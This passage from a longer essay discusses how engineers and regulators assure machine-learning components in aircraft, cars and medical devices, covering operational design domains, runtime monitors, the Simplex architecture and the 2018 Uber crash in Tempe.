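No regulator has a complete set of binding rules for learned components in aircraft. The second issue of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, covers AI that assists people or works with them in a team, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. EASA says the paper isn't definitive guidance. The agency began consulting on a first formal regulatory proposal in November 2025. In the meantime, it deals with applications case by case and will initially accept only models that finish learning before they enter service. It also excludes learned components from assurance levels A and B, where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous.

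A joint committee of the American body SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE is writing an industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which could do for machine learning what DO-178C does for software. The committee scheduled the first release for mid-2026 and restricted it to levels C and D, because its members couldn't agree on guidance for anything more critical. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worried the standard might not arrive in time for the agency's own rulemaking.

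The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. It has agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show compliance for a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The function is level D and the pilot can ignore the advice, but the FAA still made no allowance for the network being only one part of a larger system.

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 for cars in December 2024. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO issues before there is enough agreement for a full standard. It calls for developers to monitor the AI's performance throughout the vehicle's life, which is sensible because they can miss a lot at the start. But a team that follows it still has to devise its own way to relate the images in its data to the road.

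### Trials of the Overarching Properties

The Overarching Properties avoid some of these difficulties because they state which properties a product must have and leave the applicant to argue that it has them. Researchers have tried them on several learned components, with mixed results.

*Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023) examines a monitor for the battery that powers an aircraft's data recorder for several minutes when the normal supply fails. One network estimates how worn the battery is and another how much charge it has left, so that the battery needs maintenance less often. Both learned from NASA's laboratory records of just four lithium-ion batteries. The engineers trained the wear network on three of them and kept the fourth for testing. They trained the charge network on one battery.

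Daw and Holloway report that the wear monitor team established Innocuity but could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness, because it couldn't show that the data were representative enough. That conclusion is fair, given that the data came from four batteries. If the data stand in for the detailed specification, a gap in the data is also a gap in the specification, and it undermines any test that uses similar data.

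The success with Innocuity is harder to explain. In the 2023 version of the argument, the engineers couldn't point to the surplus parts of a network, so they argued indirectly. They would identify every failure that could do harm, write requirements to deal with each, and conclude that a network which met its requirements had no harmful parts. But that makes Innocuity depend on Correctness, which the team couldn't fully show. The most likely explanation for the result is that the monitor is a level D function, so even its failures have only minor effects. That is a good reason to call the monitor harmless, but it doesn't apply to a brake, whose failure can do serious harm.

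In the runway study, Paul and colleagues assume level A and have changed their argument accordingly. They now accept that the network will sometimes give a wrong answer to a normal picture, and that no requirement on the network can prevent this. Other parts of the aircraft may have to catch the error, which is the purpose of the rule about three disagreeing cameras. The argument still depends on the premise that every possible failure has been identified, which they admit is hard to prove.

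In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) tested ADIMA, a system that identifies devices plugged into an aircraft's computer. It passes a range of currents through the device, records the voltages and gives the resulting curve to a small network, which classifies the device as one of four colours of LED. The researchers measured 20 LEDs of each colour 20 times. The network made no mistakes on these data.

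They then connected motors, and also tried empty sockets. The network misclassified every one, mostly with 100 per cent confidence. It could not output "none of these", because it divides a total probability of one among the four colours. Marks's tank classifier has the same defect when shown a kumquat. The defect is much more serious in an aircraft, because the safety assessment lists driving the wrong device as a fire hazard with potentially catastrophic effects.

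The remedy was a second network, which compresses each curve to two numbers and tries to rebuild it. Because it was trained only on LEDs, it rebuilds their curves almost perfectly and other curves badly. The typical error was 0.00006 for a healthy LED and 0.1 for an unknown device, so a threshold between them is easy to set. This check caught the motors and the empty sockets, but it missed a different make of green LED that behaved electrically like a blue one, and the classifier labelled it blue.

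Luettig and colleagues also compared ADIMA with EASA's objectives. The work was much like following DO-178C, they found. They could cover most of the objectives that applied, but more than a dozen remained open. Some of these didn't apply to the less critical version of the system, and others required plans outside the scope of a research project. Using the Overarching Properties, the team found problems that are harder to solve with more paperwork. They couldn't show that they had listed every condition affecting the curves, couldn't measure how much test data was enough, and didn't know whether they had found all the sources of unintended behaviour. A developer who can identify exactly which part of the argument is missing is in a better position than one with a perfect test score, even if neither should get approval yet.

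### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reconstructed the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

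| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected her, and the software labelled her a vehicle. |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected her. The label became "other". |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The label switched back and forth between "vehicle" and "other". |
| 2.6 | The label became "bicycle". |
| 1.5 | The label returned to "other", and the software planned to steer around her. |
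| 1.2 | The label was "bicycle" again, directly in the car's path. A one-second delay on braking began. |
| 0.2 | The delay ended. The car sounded an alarm and started to slow down. |
| 0.02 | The operator took hold of the steering wheel. |

The car was doing about 71 km/h when the radar detected her, roughly 110 metres away. With moderately hard braking, it could have stopped in about 30 metres.

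The learned component never settled on a label for the woman crossing the road and never chose the right one, but the software around it made those errors fatal. That software predicted where an object would go partly from its label, and it had no provision for pedestrians who cross a road outside a crossing. Each time the label changed, it also discarded the object's earlier positions. So although the woman was walking steadily across the road, the software kept treating her as a new, stationary object or as traffic keeping to its lane.

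Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay to keep the car from doing more than it should, because they were worried about false alarms and unnecessary hard braking. The delay used up most of the time the car had left to respond. Much as MCAS relied on the crew to react promptly, the delay relied on the operator to step in, but she had been looking at her phone.

The car largely followed its written rules, but it failed to do what people needed from it. The failure was one of Intent, since people cross roads outside crossings every day and engineers know this without a dataset. Marks is right to call it a failure by programmers and testers. The Safety Board spread the responsibility more widely, giving the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listing Uber's weak procedures for assessing risk and supervising its operators among the contributing factors.

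More pictures of people with bicycles might have improved the label, but they would not have supplied the missing provision. The partial specification about solid objects would have helped more. Although it doesn't mention pedestrians, crossings or bicycles, testing against it would have shown that the software discarded an object's movement history whenever the label changed. Uber later changed the software to keep that history.

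### Russell's objection

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks engineers shouldn't give machines fixed objectives. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argues that people can't write down everything they care about, and that a capable machine will sacrifice whatever they left out. He wants machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from how people behave. He discusses the Google system that labelled black people as gorillas, and suspects that its developers used a loss function that treated all labelling mistakes as equally bad. With a thousand categories, there are nearly a million ways to mistake one for another, and nobody has written down how bad each one would be.

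Uncertainty is useful in his scheme because it gives a machine a reason to let people stop it. Suppose a machine estimates that an action has a 70 per cent chance of leaving its owner 10 points better off and a 30 per cent chance of leaving her 20 points worse off. If it acts at once, the average result is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If it lets her veto the action, and she knows which case she is in, the average rises to 7 because she blocks the action when it would harm her. A machine that was certain of its objective would calculate no gain from asking her.

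A safety engineer could reply that this arithmetic holds only if the owner is paying attention and has time to answer. An emergency braking system has about a second to act, and the safety driver in Tempe, who could have overridden the car, was looking at her phone. The loss function also shapes a pedestrian detector only during training. Once in the car, the detector converts images into bounding boxes and doesn't pursue the loss. Russell's worry about machines finding harmful ways to reach their goals applies much more strongly to systems that plan.

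The engineer's strongest point is that a system is harder to check if it keeps learning. If a car made daily updates to its estimate of what people want, yesterday's tests would have been run on a system that has since changed. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after approval, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service, and it intends to start with learned AI.

Russell is right that the first specification will be wrong somewhere, as it was for MCAS and in Tempe. But for a component like a brake, the people who maintain the specification are better placed than the component to deal with that uncertainty, and they can correct the specification between tested versions. They can also account for some of the uncertainty in fixed rules that anyone can test, such as "Slow down if something is ahead and you can't tell what it is". In Tempe, that rule would have applied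 5.2 seconds before the impact, when the label first became "other".

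## Stating the scope: intended use and operating conditions

Uber's software did not account for people who cross a road away from a crossing. Its engineers could have added that ability, or Uber could have declared that the car was only for roads that nobody crosses on foot, such as motorways. Such a declaration narrows the product's scope without improving its behaviour. Narrowing the scope is often sensible for a learned component, because engineers can say where they have tested it long before they can say what it has learned. But it also moves some of the risk to anyone who uses the product outside its limits.

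A statement of scope covers the product's intended use and its operational design domain. The intended use is what the maker offers the product for, and for whom. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which an automated function is designed to work properly. For example, an automatic emergency brake might be intended to help an attentive driver avoid collisions on public roads. Its operational design domain might be speeds up to 80 km/h, in daylight or under street lighting, with no snow on the camera.

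People can depart from a system's intended use while staying within its operating conditions, or the reverse. A driver who relies on automatic braking in thick fog is using it for its intended purpose, but outside its operating conditions. If a police force uses the same system's camera to count demonstrators on a bright afternoon, the conditions are suitable but the ​use is not the intended one. A sensor can often measure fog, but the car has hardly any way to detect why somebody wants the pictures, so limits on purpose depend more on contracts, training and law.

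### How engineers write a domain

The car industry developed the idea first. ISO 34501 defines the operational design domain as the conditions in which a driving system is "specifically designed to function", including limits on place, weather and time of day. A companion standard, ISO 34503, sorts these conditions into scenery, environment and dynamic elements such as traffic. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) turns the standard into a template that a computer can check. Its example is a road in Sweden with clear markings and a lane between 2.7 and 3.2 metres wide. The template has no default for the direction of travel, so the engineer must choose left or right and can't accidentally describe a car tested in Sweden as fit for Britain.

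Engineers can write the list restrictively, so that the domain includes only what the list names, or permissively, so that it includes everything the list doesn't exclude. Skoglund and colleagues choose the restrictive form, which is safer for a learned component because engineers can seldom list everything that might cause it to make errors.

### The weld inspector

Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, explain the idea to railway engineers using a case from Renault, a system that inspects welds on car bodies. It classifies a photograph of a weld as "OK", "KO" (defective) or "UNKNOWN", and a human operator checks every weld that it doesn't pass. The European Trustworthy AI Foundation's *Renault Welding inspection* states the system's intended purpose separately from its domain. The purpose is to reduce the number of welds that operators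 have to inspect, without ever passing a defective one.

The domain limits the brightness of the picture, the rotation of the weld and the shift of the part from its usual position. But the published figures differ, and so do the limits in Confiance AI's *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol*, which governed a competition to build the system.

| Limit | Lefebvre Renard and colleagues | European Trustworthy AI Foundation | Confiance AI's robustness tests |
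|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Limited, but no figure | 60 to 140 lumens | Until a person can't see the weld |
| Rotation | 30° either way | 10° either way | 30° either way |
| Shift | Up to 5 mm | 5 mm, or about 100 pixels | Up to 20 pixels |

A weld rotated by 20° is therefore inside the domain on one account and outside it on another. The tests cover three times the rotation that the foundation allows but, at 100 pixels to 5 millimetres, only a fifth of the permitted shift along each axis. Nobody can check the brightness limit as written, because it is in lumens, which measure the total light that a lamp gives out, not the brightness of a picture. Confiance AI's *FAQ* calls one dark picture ambiguous and close to the edge of the domain. This was only a competition, but a supplier with these documents couldn't tell a customer which welds the product covers.

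The foundation does require the system to answer "UNKNOWN" outside its domain and leave the weld to the operator. The competition's scoring supports this rule. The penalty for passing a weld is 3,000 points if it is defective and 0.4 if it is sound. The penalty for answering "UNKNOWN" is 41 points for a defective weld and 20 for a sound one. About 1.4 per cent of the welds in the foundation's data are defective. If a picture gives the system no useful information, the average penalty for passing the weld is 0.014 × 3,000 + 0.986 × 0.4, or about 42 points. The average penalty for answering "UNKNOWN" is 0.014 × 41 + 0.986 × 20, or about 20. With these penalties, the system should pass a weld only if the chance of a defect is below roughly one in 150.

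### Combinations and missing conditions

Confiance AI scores robustness to blur, brightness, rotation and shift separately. If each factor has a low, a middle and a high setting, there are 81 combinations, and varying one factor at a time from the middle settings covers only nine. An image of a weld that is dim, rotated and shifted can therefore fall within the stated operating domain even though no one has tested that combination.

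Operating conditions that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Suppose an emergency brake detects pedestrians 40 metres ahead, and its operating domain allows speeds up to 90 km/h on wet or dry roads. At 90 km/h (25 metres per second), the car stops in 39 metres on a dry road, where it decelerates at 8 metres per second squared. On a wet road, where it might manage only 4, it needs 78 metres, which is too far to stop before reaching the pedestrian. A correct domain would include the relation v² ≤ 2a × 40, where v is the speed and a is the deceleration. This limits the speed on the wet road to about 64 km/h, or less once we allow for any delay in the brakes.

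*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster et al., 2026) calls a domain's parameters and their ranges its taxonomy, and the relations between the parameters its ontology. Experts can often state the ranges, but the relations can be almost impossible to write down in advance, especially if they depend on something as complex as the weather.

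A restrictive list excludes unlisted conditions only within the categories it covers. If it has an entry for precipitation that permits only rain, snow is excluded. But if it has no entry for the height of the sun, it doesn't exclude a low winter sun that blinds the camera, and the car will keep driving.

### Deriving the domain from data

Christensen and colleagues, who work at the German Aerospace Center, draw the boundary from recorded conditions instead of an expert's list:

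1. Engineers collect points that belong in the domain and others that don't. For the brake, each point might be a speed and a level of grip, with successful stops inside and collisions on the test track outside.
2. Each inside point gets a bell-shaped function, which equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance.
3. For any new condition, the method combines these values into a single affinity, α = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − α_N).
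4. The condition is inside if α reaches a threshold, which engineers set using data they have held back and the share of valid conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake.
5. If a known outside point scores too high, the method shrinks the function that contributes most and repeats until every such point is clearly outside.

For example, a condition that scores 0.6 for one recorded stop and 0.5 for another has an affinity of 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. With a threshold of 0.7, the condition is inside the domain, although neither stop would have been enough alone. The method can also exclude the combination of high speed and wet conditions from the brake's domain without anyone writing the formula, because no successful stop happened there.

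This improves on a list of ranges, but it can't find a condition that nobody recorded. If the data don't include the height of the sun, the derived domain won't either. The method also assumes that a component that works under one set of conditions will work under similar ones, which may not be true of a neural network. And the data show the conditions in which engineers have tested the brake, which may not be the ones in which people need it. Leaving rainy nights out of the domain because nobody tested on one is honest, but it doesn't help pedestrians who are out on those nights.

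### A domain for AI in general

Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in software safety, would extend the idea to every kind of AI system. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), she argues that nobody can assess the safety of a general model without knowing its application, because it has too many possible uses and risks. Aviation regulators similarly approve a particular aircraft design, not vehicles in general. She proposes describing each system under five headings: its application, the people involved, the ways harm could arise (such as through training data or the user interface), protected characteristics such as age and race, and the assets at stake. A model that serves several applications would need a risk assessment for each.

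Khlaaf is right to demand separate assessments, which would prevent a good result in one field from counting as evidence in another. But her headings are mostly prompts for a risk assessor. "Human health" is a use, not a condition like 10° of rotation, and no instrument can measure whether an input falls within it. Khlaaf also does not say how to estimate the likelihood of each harm. Her proposal therefore helps define the intended use more than the operating domain.

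### European law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use that the provider (usually the maker) intends, including the specific context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. The legal definition of purpose therefore includes part of the operating domain. The Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, whose providers must assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as those of the intended purpose.

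According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a distributor, importer, user or other third party takes over the provider's duties if they rebrand a system, substantially modify it or change its intended purpose, making it high-risk. If an employer buys software for sorting customers' letters and uses it to rank job applicants, the employer becomes the provider and has to meet the requirements for hiring software, because hiring is a high-risk area. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, warns that the intended purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems can be harder to discern, which makes a change of purpose harder to spot.

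These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

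Liability law will change sooner. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 and counts software as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's presentation and instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users, and any ability to keep learning after sale. For a product meant to prevent damage, such as an emergency brake, they must also consider whether it failed to do so.

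This test is much closer to the desired behaviour than to the specification, because it depends on what the public may expect, not on what the maker wrote. It also covers the requirement that a system do no more than it was designed to do. Under the EU directive's recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes.

### Medical devices in the United States

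The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a medical device according to its intended use, which the agency judges from the maker's objective intent. Evidence of that intent includes labels, advertisements, the device's design and the way the maker distributes it. The "indications for use" are narrower and describe the condition and patients the device is for.

A learned component complicates the statement of scope, because its makers will want to retrain it. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues note that retraining a model after its inputs have drifted can mean revising its operating domain as well, which is slow and expensive. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve some changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the maker describes the changes, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once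 the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application.

The plan must keep the device within its intended use. The maker of an eye-screening program might get advance approval to support a second camera if the program reaches a specified accuracy on that camera's pictures. The maker couldn't use the plan to have the program diagnose a different disease. This suits design ethics because the maker states the limits of a change before it has results to defend.

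### IDx-DR

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device to screen for an eye disease without a clinician interpreting the result. The disease is diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. A member of staff photographs both eyes, and if the pictures are good enough, the software reports whether it has detected "more than mild" retinopathy. If it has, the patient should see an eye specialist. Otherwise, the patient should be screened again in 12 months.

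Michael Abràmoff and colleagues described the trial in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2018. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Existing staff with no experience of eye photography operated the device after four hours' training. An independent reading centre judged each patient from more detailed pictures taken by specialist photographers. Of the 900 patients, 819 had complete results.

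The device detected 87.2 per cent of patients with the disease (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of those without it (its specificity), against targets of 85 and 82.5 per cent. Both results are corrected for the deliberate recruitment of higher-risk patients. The FDA announced the uncorrected figures, which were 87.4 and 89.5 per cent. The device met both targets, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8 to 91.2 per cent, so the true sensitivity could be below the target.

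The authorisation set these limits:

- Patients had to be at least 22 years old, with diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy.
- Clinics were not to screen pregnant patients, because the disease can progress very quickly in pregnancy.
- They were also not to screen people with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, or people with a history of laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye.
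- The pictures had to come from one camera, the Topcon NW400.
- The result covered diabetic retinopathy, including swelling at the centre of the retina, and no other disease.

The limits on which patients the device may be used for affect what a result means, even if the device is equally accurate for everyone. About 24 per cent of the patients in the trial had the disease. Among 1,000 such patients, the device would miss 31 and correctly clear 689, so about 4 per cent of its negative results would be wrong. If a clinic instead screened 1,000 people who already had a diagnosis, and 60 per cent of them had more than mild disease, the device would miss 77, who would be told they can wait a year. It would correctly clear 363, so about one negative result in six would be wrong.

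### What the maker owes outside the limits

American law generally lets doctors use an authorised device outside its indications, so a maker can't assume that clinics will stay within them. The FDA doesn't treat such a use as one the maker intended merely because the maker knows about it. The maker still has some duty to clinics that use the device this way, and how much depends on how predictable the misuse is and how easily the maker could prevent it. The maker doesn't owe them good results, since nobody has shown that the device can produce them in such uses.

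The maker can easily have the software check the camera model and refuse pictures from an unsupported one, so a warning in the manual against connecting a different camera isn't enough. Pregnancy is harder to screen for because the software can't reliably detect it from the pictures. The maker can explain why the limit exists and have the software prompt staff about pregnancy before each examination. If staff then enter a false answer, the clinic is mostly to blame.

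The most likely misuse breaks no rules and occurs when a patient hears "negative" and concludes that her eyes are healthy, although the device wasn't looking for glaucoma. Any designer could predict this, so the maker should word the result to prevent it and test the wording on patients. The maker's duty also grows if complaints or service records reveal a pattern of use outside the stated scope. For example, if many clinics are screening pregnant women, the maker should warn them, change the product, or run a trial on pregnant patients and apply to extend the scope.

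### Narrow scope as a way to shift blame

Makers write their own scope statements and have an interest in writing them narrowly. A maker can restrict a product to "attentive" users, sell it to people who want to stop paying attention, and cite the manual after an accident. The product can then satisfy "what it was designed to do" because the maker excluded the difficult situations from the stated scope.

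European law gives providers some room to influence whether a system counts as a safety component by how they describe its purpose. Under the recitals of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an AI system fulfils a safety function only if preventing or reducing a risk to people or property is its intended purpose, "as determined by the provider". Systems meant solely for convenience or user assistance don't count. A company could describe a camera that stops lift doors from closing on people as a way to make boarding smoother. On that test alone, the camera wouldn't be a safety component, although passengers would rely on it in the same way. The company would have to describe the camera consistently, since its advertising and technical documents also count under the AI Act.

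The AI Act has another gap of this kind. Someone who turns an AI system into a high-risk one becomes its new provider, and the original provider must normally cooperate and hand over the technical information they need. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed in this way. That is reasonable for a small firm whose customer ignores the terms, but it also lets a provider avoid the duty with a routine sentence in the contract. The new provider may then be responsible for a system it has no means of understanding.

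A statement of scope doesn't end the maker's responsibility for foreseeable misuse. Machine builders have long had to plan for workers who reach past a guard, and the European Union's new liability directive applies the same idea to software. Under its recitals, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a maker can't avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". Foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a lapse of concentration or the ordinary behaviour of children. Under the directive's articles, makers also can't exclude this liability by contract. If a defect and a clinic's mistake together injure a patient, the clinic's part doesn't reduce what the maker owes her.

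The Digital Omnibus itself takes this approach to non-consensual sexual images. The European Union bans the sale of systems intended to produce them, and of systems that lack reasonable safeguards and foreseeably and reproducibly produce them. A provider therefore can't avoid the ban by declaring another purpose, and it is hard to see why the lift company's declaration should carry more weight.

The reply is weaker where the directive does not apply. Liability arises only after someone has suffered harm, and the directive covers death, injury (including psychological injury), damage to property and loss of data. A job applicant unfairly rejected by a misused hiring tool has suffered none of these, so she would have to rely on other laws. Courts will also disagree about what was foreseeable, and an injured person's own carelessness can reduce their claim.

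Even so, a narrow statement isn't suspect in itself. IDx-DR's limits excluded many potential customers, and Renault's system has to send doubtful pictures to a paid operator. A maker is probably sincere about a limit that reduces its sales or requires extra labour. Suspicion is more reasonable if the limit costs the maker nothing, the product behaves the same on either side of it, and an ordinary user cannot tell when she has crossed it.

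## Enforcing the scope in operation

The maker of an automatic emergency brake can warn in the manual that the brake doesn't work when snow covers the camera. It can also program the car to check the camera for snow and alert the driver whenever the brake is unavailable. Unless it fails, the check also helps drivers who haven't read the warning, don't remember it or don't notice the snow.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which will replace the 2006 machinery directive, ranks these measures. A manufacturer must first design out hazards as far as possible, then add protective measures against those that remain, and only then inform users about the remaining risk. The machine's design must also prevent abnormal use that would create a risk.

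A warning does have one advantage over a built-in limit, because a user can ignore it when she has a good reason. The limit applies the designer's judgement to every case in advance, including those the designer got wrong.

### Limits on inputs and commands

The simplest way to enforce a limit is to keep unsuitable inputs away from the learned component. An eye-screening program can refuse pictures from an unsupported camera, and a car can compare its GPS position with a map of the roads it was designed for. This works well for anything a sensor can measure, as long as the check also covers combinations of conditions, such as high speed on a wet road.

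Engineers can also limit the commands the component can issue, whatever its inputs. In a lane-keeping system, they can cap the steering force so that the driver can always overpower it by hand. But they have to cap the right quantity. With MCAS, the danger came from the total of several commands, so capping each command separately was not enough.

An emergency brake is harder to limit because it needs full braking force to do its job. A designer could cap how much speed one activation removes. With a cap of 40 km/h, a false activation on a motorway slows the car from 110 to 70 km/h instead of stopping it in front of a lorry. But in a real emergency at 70 km/h, the car still hits the obstacle at 30 km/h unless the driver brakes as well.

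### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor watches the system in operation and intervenes when the system crosses a limit. The monitor can apply a rule about results without an explanation of how the learned component produced them.

Khlaaf distinguishes a system requirement, which states what a system is for, from a safety requirement, which limits the harm it may do in the process. Her example is a self-driving car that needs to change lanes before a turn. It must not cross the lane boundary if that would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

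A monitor can enforce the braking limit with simple arithmetic. A car closing at w metres per second on a gap of g metres must brake at w²/(2g) metres per second squared to avoid a collision, so keeping that braking to at most 2 metres per second squared requires a gap of at least w²/4 metres. If the car behind is 10 metres per second faster, the monitor blocks the lane change when the gap is less than 25 metres. A real monitor would add room for the other driver's reaction time. It should probably also protect drivers who are speeding, since designers know that people speed.

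Even a fairly basic independent system can make a large difference. The Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe came with its own emergency brake, but Uber turned it off while Uber's software drove, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with the brake working. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of them and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three.

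### A simple controller in reserve

A monitor that finds a problem needs something to hand control to. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), the computer scientist Lui Sha described one such fallback, the Simplex architecture. A complex controller normally runs the system, while a simple, thoroughly verified controller stands by. A switch keeps checking whether the simple controller could still bring the system to safety from its present state, and hands control to it before that becomes impossible.

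The complex controller can then make any mistake without causing an accident, as long as the switch and the simple controller work. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controller uses control laws based on those of the older 747.

The aviation standard ASTM F3269 applies the same idea. ASTM, an American standards body, published it for drones in 2017 and widened it to other aircraft in 2021. It adds a component that checks inputs, and it allows several recovery functions for different kinds of trouble.

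American F-16 fighters have carried a similar system since 2014, with a human pilot in place of the complex controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. It has saved more than ten pilots. Its designers' aims were, in order of priority, to do no harm, to avoid impeding the pilot, and to avoid the ground. They ranked not impeding the pilot above avoiding the ground because pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting low flying.

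### A learned speed controller in a fixed envelope

Suppose a neural network controls a car's speed as it approaches stationary obstacles. The simple controller can only brake, at 8 metres per second squared. From 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the car needs 25 metres to stop. The engineers want 2 metres to spare, so they might set the monitor to switch to the simple controller when the car is 27 metres from an obstacle.

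That would be too late. If the monitor checks ten times a second and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, 0.3 seconds can pass before the car slows down. Suppose a limiter holds the network's acceleration to 3 metres per second squared. In the worst case, the network accelerates at that rate the whole time, so the car covers 6.1 metres and reaches 20.9 metres per second. It then needs another 27.3 metres to stop. A car that switched at 27 metres would hit the obstacle at more than 35 km/h.

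The correct switching distance is

d = 2 + vt + ½pt² + (v + pt)²/2a,

where v is the speed, t the delay, p the greatest acceleration the limiter allows, and a the braking deceleration. Here d is 35.4 metres. If the limiter allowed only 1 metre per second squared, the monitor could wait until 33.8 metres, so a tighter limit on commands leaves the network in control for longer. The engineers don't need to know anything about the network to prove this. They could replace it with a random number generator and the car would still stop in time.

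However, the proof holds only if its assumptions do. On a wet road where the brakes slow the car at 4 metres per second squared, a car that switched at 35.4 metres would hit the obstacle at about 51 km/h. The monitor must either measure the grip or be set for a wet road, which means switching at 63 metres even on dry days.

Simplex protects much better against bad decisions than against bad perception, because the monitor also needs the distance to the obstacle. If that distance comes from a network that has failed to detect a pedestrian in a dark coat, the monitor receives no distance and never acts. A separate sensor, such as radar, reduces this danger.

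### Unfamiliar inputs

A learned component tends to work on inputs similar to its training data, but a sensor can't measure that similarity. Engineers have tried to build monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs, which is called out-of-distribution detection. Some methods use the network's own confidence, and others measure how far an input lies from the training examples. The aircraft system that identified LEDs used another approach, a second network meant to reconstruct each input.

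All these monitors can raise a false alarm by rejecting a familiar input, or miss an unfamiliar input by accepting it. Engineers can usually reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

Because unfamiliar inputs are rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if it detects unfamiliar inputs well. Suppose a monitor flags 90 per cent of unfamiliar pictures and 5 per cent of familiar ones, and one picture in a thousand is unfamiliar. Out of 100,000 pictures, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags about 5,000, so fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms are real. At ten pictures a second, the car gets a false alarm every two seconds on average. The designer can require several alarms in a row before the car responds, but successive pictures are so similar that false alarms also tend to come in runs.

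Misses are harder to measure. Christensen and colleagues can control how many valid conditions their method wrongly excludes, because they have held back examples of valid conditions. But nobody has a representative sample of all unfamiliar conditions, so nobody can guarantee a low miss rate in a comparable way. Their method avoids neural detectors because a learned detector would need its own assurance and its own operational design domain.

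The experimental evidence is mixed. In the 2023 OpenOOD v1.5 comparison, Jingyang Zhang and colleagues tested dozens of methods on the same image classifiers, and none was best everywhere. On a large standard set of photographs, the better methods gave an unfamiliar picture a higher alarm score than a familiar one roughly 95 per cent of the time when the two were obviously different. The figure was nearer 80 per cent when the two looked similar, and guessing would score 50. The LED system had the same weakness when it missed the unusual green LED.

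Yucen Lily Li and colleagues doubt that better tuning will fix this. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), they argue that a classifier learns only what separates its own classes, so a network trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane a dog if the picture contains a feature that distinguishes dogs from cats. Joris Guérin and colleagues argued in 2023 that a network can also be wrong about familiar inputs, so even a perfect detector of unfamiliar ones would let many errors through.

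These detectors are still useful if an alarm triggers a minimally disruptive response, such as slowing down slightly. They are too unreliable to be the only safeguard against a fatal mistake by the network.

### The European rule for self-evolving machines

The European Union's new machinery regulation contains the closest legal counterpart to "and no more". Under Annex III, control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with some autonomy must not cause the machine to "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space".

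Engineers can enforce the limit on movement with a monitor. If a robot arm moves at 2 metres per second and can slow down at 10 metres per second squared, it needs 20 centimetres to stop, so the monitor must start braking it at least that far from the boundary. The limit on the task is much harder to enforce. A packing robot can crush a bottle without leaving its permitted space, and whether it has exceeded its task depends on how the maker defined the task. A definition as broad as "handling goods" makes the limit easy to satisfy.

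The same section bars changes to the machine's settings or rules, including changes made while it learns, if they could create a hazard. People must be able to correct the machine at all times, and the maker must enable it to record data on safety-related decisions and keep them for a year. But the regulation's list of definitions doesn't include "self-evolving", so people could argue over whether the term covers a network that stopped learning at the factory. The regulation also excludes ordinary motor vehicles, so it wouldn't apply to a car's emergency brake.

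The regulation applies from 20 January 2027. The European Union's Digital Omnibus of July 2026 did not change that date or the rule on task and movement space, but it requires the European Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI to the same annex. These must apply by 2 August 2028.

### Driver assistance on the wrong roads

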